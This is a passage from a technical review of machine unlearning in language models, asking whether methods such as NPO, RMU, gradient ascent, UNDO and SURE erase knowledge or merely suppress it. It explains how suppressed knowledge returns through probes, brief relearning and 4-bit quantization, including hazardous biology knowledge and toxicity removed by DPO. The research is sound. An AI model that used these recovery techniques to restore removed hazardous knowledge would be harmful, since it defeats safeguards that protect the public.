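When the compressing half learned at the same rate, resetting the bias achieved nothing (0.501), and the score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes could still detect some of the feature, so erasure was incomplete, but most of the easily readable information was gone. The frozen network had kept this information only because training could not change it.

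Samanta and colleagues also found that training only the other 15 outputs could weaken the feature, even with no loss on its own output. They attribute this to interference, since a feature that shares dimensions with others disturbs the predictions the network must keep. A loss on outputs can therefore erode knowledge that makes those predictions worse. However, their network had to fit 16 features into four dimensions, and it is unclear whether a single fact in a large language model interferes nearly as much.

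### What the output reveals and what the hidden state keeps

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) restates the ambiguity in terms of information. For each prediction, the network turns the context $C$ (the prompt and the tokens so far) into a final hidden vector $R$. An output matrix $W$ and bias $b$ turn $R$ into logits, $WR + b$, from which the model draws a token $Z$. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, such as the rower's home town. The mutual information $I(S;R)$ measures how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $S$, and is zero if $R$ reveals nothing about $S$.

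For any direction $v$ of length 1 in the hidden space, the hidden vector splits into

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

Here $r_0$ is the average hidden vector, $\mu_S$ is the average displacement along $v$ for a given $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. If $\mu_S$ differs from town to town, the hidden vector carries information about the town.

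That information may never reach the output. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a shift along $v$ has no effect if all entries of $Wv$ are equal. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which any entry departs from a common value. The theorem then gives two bounds:

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

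where $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\zeta$, and $N$, the entropy power, is a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution.

For the upper bound, replacing content $s$ by $s'$ changes each logit by at most $\varepsilon\,|\mu_s-\mu_{s'}|$, apart from the constant shared by all logits. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is at most half the square of that change, and averaging the squared differences over random pairs gives a variance. For the lower bound, projecting $R$ onto $v$ gives the signal $\mu_S$ plus the noise $\zeta$, and the bound compares the two. If $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 4, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output contains at most 0.0004 nats of information about the content, while the hidden vector contains at least 0.80. Since $\varepsilon$ depends on the output matrix and $\mu_S$ on the layers below it, the first bound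 can shrink to zero while the second stays the same.

The theorem's assumptions are harder to accept than its general picture. It requires $\zeta$ to be normally distributed noise, and both $\zeta$ and $\xi$ to be independent of the context and the content. But a transformer computes $R$ from $C$ without randomness, so $R$ cannot vary once the context is fixed. The lower bound also requires $\mu_S$ to vary continuously. Towns form a finite list, so the entropy power is zero, which makes the bound zero too.

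Another difficulty is that only the upper bound is conditional on the context. If a question has one correct answer, the context already determines $S$, so $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is zero for every model, including one that answers "Trieste". Meanwhile, $I(S;R)$ can be large even in a model that never read about the rower, because $R$ encodes her name and her name determines her home town. The linear algebra argument still holds because it needs none of these assumptions and relies only on the fact that hidden vectors can differ along a direction that the output matrix maps to zero.

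### Reading the hidden states

To test whether unlearned models contain such hidden information, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix, or probe, on each layer's hidden states. They trained the probes to generate answers to 80% of the forget questions and tested them on the rest. One MUSE question was about the year in which a television presenter had hosted a stag party. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model 2000, but probes at layer 28 of both models gave the correct year, 2005.

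On TOFU, models unlearned with almost all the methods leaked more through the probes than through their own answers. The probes also recovered forgotten news articles and hazardous biology knowledge. RMU had resisted linear probes, but on the biology questions the new probes recovered more from RMU than from NPO or SimNPO, even though RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the three.

The study has no retrained reference model, so it doesn't show how well such a probe does on a model that never learned the answers. This matters for TOFU, where the training answers about an author may help the probe predict the held-out ones. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also provides contrary evidence. In models unlearned with RMU and NPO, its internal readout fell to the level for items that a model doesn't know. The paper classifies both methods as erasure because no prompt brings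 the knowledge back, though it accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. Under the definition used here, fast relearning would still count as suppression.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which adds the probes to the objective:

$$\min_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_p(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))\big]$$

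$\mathcal{L}_r$ is the retain loss, $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the average loss of probes at a few chosen layers, $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the best set of probes that can be trained on the current model, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the probe loss. The model has to make even these probes fail. Two models with the same outputs can now have different losses if the probes can detect the difference between them.

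An experiment on MUSE's news articles compared PARS with NPO and with NPO plus sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model to withstand small changes to its weights. Relearning took 75 steps on a small part of the forget set.

| Method | Reproducing forget articles, before → after relearning | Answering forget questions, before → after relearning | Answering retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
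| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 41.8 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 41.7 |

After relearning, PARS scored about 35% lower than SAM on reproduction and 10% lower on questions. The paper's text gives these figures as 61% and 19%, but its table does not support them. The improvement was partial and added about two hours of training.

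On TOFU, PARS gave the fewest correct answers before relearning, but after relearning it did no better than NPO, with both at 20.4. On a test for memorized text, PARS scored −104.6, the original model −1.8, and the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower scores as better, but a model that had never read the texts would probably not score anywhere near −104.6, so this looks more like extreme suppression than ignorance.

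### Would matching outputs on enough inputs force erasure?

Controlling outputs is a reasonable goal when users can reach a model only through prompts, but it is not enough when they can train the weights. A defender of output losses can argue that the only problem is a forget set that is too small. If a model matched the retrained reference on every possible prompt, nobody could get the fact out by asking, and it would seem odd to say that the model still knew it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes a similar view of the goal, treating output control and weight protection as separate lines of research.

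Two models can give the same output on every input and still respond differently to further training. For example, a model with weights $a$ and $b$ and output $f(x) = abx$ outputs zero for every $x$ when $a = 0$, whatever $b$ is. If it is then trained towards a target $t$ with the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)-t)^2$ and learning rate $\eta$, the first step moves $a$ to $\eta t b x$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, because the gradient for $b$ contains the factor $a$. The output becomes $\eta t b^2x^2$. From the same starting output, a model with $b = 5$ therefore moves 625 times as far towards the target as one with $b = 0.2$.

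In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the same point in language models using distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. To test removing Korean, they pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the reference model on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. A parallel experiment, using models with 300 million weights, targeted multiplication and division for removal while keeping addition and subtraction.

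In both experiments the students' KL divergence from the reference fell towards zero. The loss specifies the reference's whole output distribution on both forget and retain text, which is a far better target than gradient ascent or NPO provide. All three models were then trained for 500 steps on the forget data (about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language experiment). The recovery recorded at each point is the best across ten learning rates.

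The student that started from the original weights relearned quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned much more slowly, at nearly the same speed as the reference. Lee and colleagues show learning curves and give no ratio, but the order was the same at every learning rate, for both Korean and arithmetic. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from what remained of the starting weights.

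The student with the original weights might learn any new subject faster, not only Korean, because it had been through more training in total. Teaching all three models an unrelated skill would have tested this. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, from networks simple enough that the stored knowledge can be read directly from the weights. Supposedly erased knowledge was still there. It came back even when the further training used other data, because the network tended to return to its original encoding, so new learning can hardly explain the recovery.

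### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who had the retrained reference would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher instead and again trained a student from random weights. If the teacher's outputs don't express the knowledge, a student trained only on those outputs can't acquire it. The weakness of output losses is useful here, because knowledge that the teacher retains but doesn't express is not passed on to the student.

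They produced teachers with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes predictions on forget text towards equal probability for every token. Gradient difference raised the prediction loss on Korean from 3.5 to about 35, with little change on English. MaxEnt ended at only 12.5, the loss given by equal probabilities over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. With every method, the distilled student relearned more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the forget data.

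The result depends on how well the teacher suppresses the knowledge. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, and kept only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 80%. RMU's student was also less resistant to relearning than MaxEnt's.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. The compromise, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta_s$ and then repairs the damage by distillation from the undamaged copy:

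$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha c N$$

$N$ is random noise, $c$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the old weights are gone). Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but repair took more compute. For Korean this trade-off was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. Shrinking the old weights mattered more than adding noise. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

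UNDO also withstood 500 steps of relearning better than SAM and another method designed for robustness, in both the Korean and the arithmetic experiments. But its results on WMDP were less favourable. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The model relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and utility. Stronger damage lowered MMLU accuracy further. The original model scored 0.55, while the repaired models scored 0.49 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.37 at 0.35 and 0.25 at 0.6, which is no better than random guessing.

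The researchers attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining. In the Korean experiment, recovering from $\alpha = 0.6$ took about 35% of the pretraining corpus. The same share of Gemma's pretraining data would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

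## Why does training settle on a small change to the model?

Many weight settings give the same forget loss, so the starting weights largely determine which one training reaches. Unlearning starts from a trained model that holds the knowledge, and gradient training tends to stop at a solution close to that model.

### The nearest solution

The simplest case is a single logit that is a weighted sum of feature activations, $z = w \cdot a$. The forget loss depends on the weights only through $z$, so its gradient is $\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_f}{\partial z}\,a$, a multiple of the activation vector. Every training step therefore moves the weights along $a$, and so does the whole run. Any other change with the same effect on the logit would consist of this one plus a part perpendicular to $a$, and that part makes the change longer without affecting $z$. Gradient descent thus makes the smallest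 change that produces the drop, where size means ordinary Euclidean length. To lower the logit by $d$, that change is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{d}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a$$

Feature $i$ then contributes a share $a_i^2/\lVert a \rVert^2$ of the drop, so the most active features contribute most of it, whether or not they are related to the fact.

Suppose ten features store the rower's home town, each with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1 on the logit of "Trieste", so together they contribute 10. An eleventh feature has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0 on that logit. It is shared, meaning that it is also active on much text unrelated to the rower. The squared length of the activation vector is $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 10 \times 1^2 + 10^2 = 110$. The smallest weight change that lowers the logit by 10 reduces the shared weight by 100/110, or 0.91, and each of the other ten weights by 10/110, or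 0.09. The shared feature therefore supplies 9.09 of the drop, while the ten weights that store the fact fall only from 1 to 0.91. This change has a length of 0.95. Setting those ten weights to zero would also lower the logit by 10, and would erase the fact, but that change has a length of 3.16.

The outcome depends on how active the alternative is:

| Activation of the shared feature | Part of the drop it supplies | Each fact weight afterwards |
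|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 4.74 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 0.91 |

If there is no strongly active alternative, the smallest change is erasure, or close to it. A retain loss that held the shared weight at 0 would have the same effect in this example, though a real network may have other ways to suppress the knowledge, such as through a feature active only on the forget topic.

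Lowering the logit further is a poor way to erase the fact weights. With the shared feature at 10, the fact weights reach zero only after the logit has fallen by 110. By then the shared weight is −10, which lowers the logit of "Trieste" by 100 on any other text where that feature is equally active.

The argument is exact only for a linear model trained with plain gradient descent. In a deep network, the activations change along with the weights, so the argument holds approximately for small changes and may fail for large ones. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so all weights move by similar amounts. With Adam, each of the eleven weights in the example would fall by 0.5. The fact weights would end at 0.5 and the shared feature would supply half of the drop, which is still suppression but a less extreme case.

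Developers also keep the change small by using a low learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) compares peak learning rates. The MUSE benchmark used $10^{-5}$ for unlearning, and TOFU used between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. The original training of Llama3-8B used $3 \times 10^{-4}$, at least thirty times as much. Developers have good reason to avoid higher rates for unlearning, because they tend to ruin the model's utility.

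### Nearest to the old model, or simplest?

In a linear model, the starting point explains why retraining from scratch does not leave the fact in place, even though it also uses gradient descent. Gradient descent finds the solution nearest to where it starts, and when it starts from weights of zero, that is the solution with the smallest weights. If the retained texts never activate the ten fact features, the weights on those features stay at zero. The same procedure leaves them near 1 when it starts from the finished model.

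Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, built a definition of unlearning on this difference. They consider models with enough weights to fit all their training data exactly. The original model then fits the retained data perfectly, so a retain loss cannot rule it out, although it also contains everything from the forget set. Their definition adds a measure of complexity $R$, such as the length of the weight vector, and asks for the simplest model that fits what remains:

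$$\theta_r^* \in \arg\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_r(\theta')$$

Here the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ covers all the remaining training data. In the ten-weight example, this definition requires the fact weights to be zero, because nonzero values would add length without lowering the loss on the retained texts.

The paper also proves that an update built from the original model's loss gradients achieves nothing in this setting. A model that fits every example exactly is at the minimum of the loss on each one, so all the gradients are zero and only random noise can move the weights. Language models rarely predict a text with probability 1, so the gradient for ascent is usually not zero and the result does not carry over to them directly.

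To find the simpler model without retraining, Block and colleagues search for a change $\Delta$ that leaves the model's outputs on the retained data the same to a first approximation:

$$\min_\Delta\; R(\theta^* + \Delta) + \hat{R}(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla f(\theta^*, x_i)^\top \Delta = 0 \;\text{ for every retained } x_i$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $f$ for the model's output. Within these limits the method shrinks the weights, and it alternates this step with ordinary training on retained data. The second penalty, $\hat{R}$, restrains the size and direction of $\Delta$, because the approximation is reliable only near the original weights. That brings back some of the preference for nearby solutions.

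The researchers prove guarantees for linear models and some small networks, and two of their three experiments use images. The definition is harder to apply to a language model, because the simplest model that fits a few thousand retained texts would lose almost everything those texts do not mention. The definition is therefore useful only if the retained data represent everything worth keeping.

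### The thin-wrapper account

The first evidence that training makes small changes around existing abilities came from studies of fine-tuning in general. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning changes what a model learned in pretraining or only how the model uses it. If the pretrained model computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model might compute $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small added transformation that they called a wrapper.

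In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to count how often a given letter occurs in strings from an artificial grammar. In one version, almost all the counting questions in pretraining were about the letter *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model did well on new strings only if they followed the same pattern, as expected if it was still counting *a* and adding one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and made it worse at counting *b*. Probes could still recover the number of *a*s from its intermediate layers.

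These results depended on the learning rate and were clearest when it was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, probes recovered less of the original count in models that had seen few questions about *b* in pretraining. Training therefore produces a thin wrapper partly because the learning rate is low.

In another experiment, closer to unlearning, the researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a plot twist. As an appropriate control, they used a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. They then trained all the models on stories with twists and used a classifier to estimate how many of the stories each model wrote contained one. Two of the fine-tuned models began at the same level as the control, 12%. After 30 steps they had reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for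 the control, and after 300 steps 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept something that made twists easier to relearn, though writing a twist is a general skill and may behave differently from a single fact.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 355 million weights, to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. They used DPO, the method NPO is based on. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Before training, they had found MLP value vectors that promote insults and obscenities, and training left these vectors almost unchanged. Every group of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

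Training lowered the coefficients of the toxic vectors by adding a small offset to the residual stream, so that the stream no longer matched the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. The offset came from many value vectors in earlier layers, most of which belonged to neurons that were inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a coefficient slightly below zero, so a small change to its value vector still adds a little to the stream, in the direction opposite to the change. Thousands of these small additions were enough to produce the offset. Strengthening the patterns of only seven toxic neurons returned the toxicity score to 0.458.

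A cosine similarity near 1 is weak evidence by itself. If ten of a model's 10,000 equal weights hold a fact and training sets those ten to zero, the fact is gone, but the cosine similarity between all the weights before and after training is still 0.9995. The finding about the toxic vectors is stronger evidence because it concerns the specific weights that hold the unwanted content.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes stayed small because such training usually penalizes KL divergence from the original model. But that penalty applies to outputs, and a small change in outputs does not require a small change in weights. Jain and colleagues found thin wrappers after ordinary fine-tuning, which normally has no such penalty, so low learning rates and a tendency to settle on the nearest solution may be enough to explain both results. The wrappers lay in a few neurons, however, while DPO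 spread its offset over many layers.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) revised the earlier account by repeating the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models with between two and eight billion weights. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, with slightly more than half contributing less to toxicity after DPO and the others contributing more.

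Transferring the shifts of every neuron that contributed less had a larger effect than DPO itself in two models and a somewhat smaller one in the other two. The value vectors had again barely moved, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The claim that training leaves the toxic vectors in place is therefore better supported than the claim that it works mainly by switching them off.

### Neurons that push against the answer

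Reducing toxicity is not the same as removing facts. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for similar behaviour after unlearning. They measured each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying its activation $h_i$ by the gradient of the answer's probability:

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

A positive $A_i$ means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means the neuron works against the answer. Erasure should reduce the positive influences. If negative influences grow instead, the model has acquired what the researchers call spurious unlearning neurons, which hide the answer while the neurons that support it remain unchanged. The shared feature in the ten-weight example becomes one of these when its weight falls from 0 to −0.91.

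They applied several unlearning methods to a Llama model with three billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about celebrities. Under most methods, negative influence grew by much more than positive influence fell. This fits the thin-wrapper account, but the measure can exaggerate the effect. When there are two possible answers, the gradient of a probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.22 at 0.33. If unlearning lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.33, a neuron's influence more than doubles even if its effect on the logits has not changed. This alone would make negative influence appear to grow with no fall in positive influence. If the probability falls almost to zero, the factor does too, and the measured influences shrink instead.

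Another of their tests gives stronger evidence. They used the logit lens to check how often intermediate layers ranked the correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. In a model that had never learned the fact, this should happen about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it happened only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers. Errors this consistent require information about which answer is right.

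The proposed remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD}(\theta^t) + \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in F}\;\sum_{i \in I^-} \big\lVert A_i^{t-1} - A_i^{t} \big\rVert_2$$

where $t$ counts the training steps and $I^-$ contains the components with negative influence. The penalty discourages each step from changing these influences, so that the forget loss has to work by reducing positive ones. In the ten-weight example, a strong enough penalty would stop the shared weight from becoming more and more negative, and the smallest remaining change would be erasure. But it would not block suppression through a shared feature that initially supported the answer, because reducing positive influence is exactly what the method permits.

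The researchers tested robustness by training the unlearned models briefly on 10% of the forget set, or on general instructions unrelated to it. The table gives accuracy on forget questions left out of this further training. All the scores were 0% before the further training because the test used only questions the unlearned model had answered wrongly.

| Method | Llama, part of forget set | Llama, general instructions | Qwen, part of forget set | Qwen, general instructions |
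|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

Each question had three options, so a model that went back to guessing would get about a third right. Scores below that level do not show that any knowledge came back, and the difference between NPO and SSIUU on Llama means little. The high scores for gradient ascent are much better evidence of suppression, although the study did not give comparable training to a model that had never learned the facts. NPO's score on Qwen, however, rose to 48% when the further training used 30% of the forget set.

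On TOFU, the same test with 10% of the forget set raised the answer score from 18 to 32 for SSIUU and from 19 to 45 for gradient difference. After training on general instructions, both methods scored 21, so SSIUU had no advantage. SSIUU seems to reduce suppression but not eliminate it.

### Does recovery retrace the path of unlearning?

If unlearning makes a small change and leaves the underlying knowledge intact, further training might recover that knowledge by reversing the change. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* tests this in two-layer networks that learn logical rules. Each rule has several clauses, such as "inputs 3, 7, 9 and 12 are all on", and the network has to recognize when at least one is true. Each clause leaves a visible pattern in the first-layer weights.

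Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognizing a target clause but barely changed the clause's pattern. The distance from the original pattern was at most 0.002, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. The distance was about 1 in new networks trained from random weights to imitate the original network on data without the target clause.

They then trained the networks further on only the other clauses, for up to 60 passes through the data. The target clause came back in 46% of the runs that had used gradient ascent, typically after 37 passes. It also came back in 83% of the runs that had used task vectors, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. It never appeared in the networks trained from random weights. When trained on the target clause itself, those networks learned it in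 17 passes, while the gradient-ascent networks relearned it in 7.

To see how recovery happens, the researchers compared two weight changes for each neuron and clause. One, $d_0$, is the difference between the unlearned and the original weights, and the other, $d_f$, is the change during recovery. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part perpendicular to it, and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

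A value of 1 means recovery moved entirely along the line of the earlier change. The averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 after unlearning with task vectors and from 0.71 to 1.00 after gradient ascent. For the target clauses alone, the gradient ascent averages ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. The researchers conclude that recovery is a directed return to the original encoding, because random drift would give lower values.

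Nearly all the movement runs along that line, but this may be partly due to the design of the task. A clause treats all its inputs alike, so any training that affects the clause will tend to move its weights by similar amounts. Two such changes would lie on nearly the same line even if the network kept no trace of its original state. The ratio is also the same whether the weights move forwards or backwards along the line. The contrast with the networks trained from random weights is better evidence that some of the original encoding remained.

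### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of allowed values, so that a large model needs less memory. As a test of unlearning, it has an advantage over further training because it supplies no new information about the forget set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied it to models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books from MUSE. With methods that included a retain loss or KL penalty, the models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. These are the results for the books, with all scores out of 100:

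| Model | Reproducing forget text, full precision → 4 bits | Answering forget questions, full precision → 4 bits | Answering retain questions, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
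| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |

The retrained reference gained nothing from rounding on these books, as expected, since it had nothing to recover. Gradient ascent alone looks robust only because it had destroyed the model. The model unlearned using NPO without a retain loss was just as damaged on the news articles, scoring 0.0 on retain questions, but rounding raised that score to 27.9. So rounding seems to have reversed both the forgetting and the damage from unlearning.

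The researchers explain the effect by the size of the weight changes. With $N$ bits, a weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the allowed values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8 bits. Unlearning moves most weights so little that the original and unlearned versions should often round to the same 4-bit value. The finer 8-bit steps preserve more of the difference, and the models indeed behaved much as they did at full precision.

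Small changes can survive rounding, because a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny change and jump by a whole step. If weights were spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 1% of a step would make about one weight in a hundred jump, and the average change across the weights would stay the same. Rounding can therefore undo unlearning only if most of the changed weights lie away from the boundaries, or if the unlearning depends on a precise pattern across many weights that scattered jumps don't reproduce.

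The proposed remedy, SURE, makes larger changes in fewer places. It selects the parts of the network where the forget loss has the largest gradients and trains only those, at learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. In the experiments on books, 4-bit rounding raised the score for reproducing the forget text from 3.2 to 66.0 for NPO with a retain loss. With SURE added, the score was 0.0 both before and after rounding. The SURE model's scores on forget questions, 31.2 before rounding and 24.4 after, were close to those of the retrained reference.

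The harm to the model's other abilities varied with the unlearning method. Adding SURE to gradient difference reduced the model's score on general factual questions from 6.7 to 0.0, and its score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers also describe SURE as very sensitive to its settings.

A change to the model can be large enough to survive rounding without erasing the fact. In the ten-weight example, if the allowed values are 0.5 apart, rounding returns each fact weight from 0.91 to its original value of 1 and moves the shared weight from −0.91 to −1. The logit is still 0 because the change to the shared weight was large enough to survive.

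## Which cheap changes lower the probability of the forget text?

In the ten-weight example, one shared feature represented every way of lowering a probability without changing the stored fact. In a real model there are several ways, and researchers can partly tell them apart by the different traces they leave.

### General loss of fluency

Anything that makes a model worse at writing English also makes the forget text less probable. Most tokens in an answer such as "She grew up in Trieste" are ordinary words, and a model that can no longer form sentences gives them all a low probability, even if its MLP layers still store facts about the rower. Gradient ascent without a retain loss ends in this state, called catastrophic collapse.

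Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give an example from a Llama model with one billion weights after gradient ascent on 20 TOFU authors. When they asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model repeated "always" over and over. Three standard measures of forgetting all gave 0.00, a perfect score: the probability of the original answer, the word overlap between that answer and the model's output, and a comparison with the probabilities of wrong answers.

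This change is the easiest to detect because it raises the loss on unrelated text and anyone who reads the output will notice it. Researchers miss it only if they look at forget-set scores alone. Li and colleagues therefore had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 5 on how natural it sounded and, separately, on how far it departed from the original.

### Probability moves to a competing token

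Token probabilities must sum to one, so any probability "Trieste" loses goes to other tokens. Training can cause this shift by raising another token's logit, without changing the value vectors that promote "Trieste".

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out which competitors gain. They consider a classifier with fixed features in which training changes only the output layer. An ascent step then moves the logits as described earlier, by $-(1-p_t)$ for the target $t$ and by $+p_j$ for every other token $j$, times a step size $\epsilon$. For small steps, the log-probability of a competitor changes by

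$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \epsilon\,(p_j - c), \qquad c = \sum_{k \neq t} p_k^2 - p_t(1-p_t)$$

A competitor's probability rises if it is above $c$ and falls if it is below. While the target is still probable, $c$ is usually negative, so every competitor's probability rises. As $p_t$ approaches zero, $c$ approaches the sum of the competitors' squared probabilities. Only the most likely tokens exceed that sum, and in a peaked distribution only one does. Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely therefore takes probability from almost every other answer too and concentrates it on the most likely one, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

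In the rower example, "Trieste" starts with a probability of 0.90, "Venice" with 0.08 and "Milan" with 0.02. If ascent acts directly on the three logits in small steps, "Venice" and "Milan" both rise at first. "Milan" reaches about 0.05 when "Trieste" has fallen to about 0.4, then declines. By the time "Trieste" reaches 0.01, "Venice" is at 0.98 and "Milan" is at 0.01. The model is now very confident in one wrong answer, whereas a model that had never read about the rower would be unsure.

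Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in DPO, using Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Almost every response they tracked became less probable, even the preferred ones that DPO is meant to promote. The lost probability went to the most probable token at each position. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

In unlearning, the forget text usually starts as the model's most probable answer, whereas DPO's dispreferred answers often come from people or other models and so may be improbable from the start. Ren and Sutherland compared these cases in a toy classifier with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most probable class, the probability went to three other likely classes and the rest hardly changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class gained and even those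 three likely classes fell. Strong squeezing should therefore appear only late in unlearning, after the forget text has become improbable.

Gradient ascent continues well into that range at nearly full strength. For a single one-token answer, NPO moves the probabilities along the same path but more slowly, because its weight $W$ changes only the length of each step. On short answers, $W$ shrinks too late to prevent squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, also attributes squeezing to pushing down too hard on answers that are already unlikely, rather than to a flaw in preference optimization itself.

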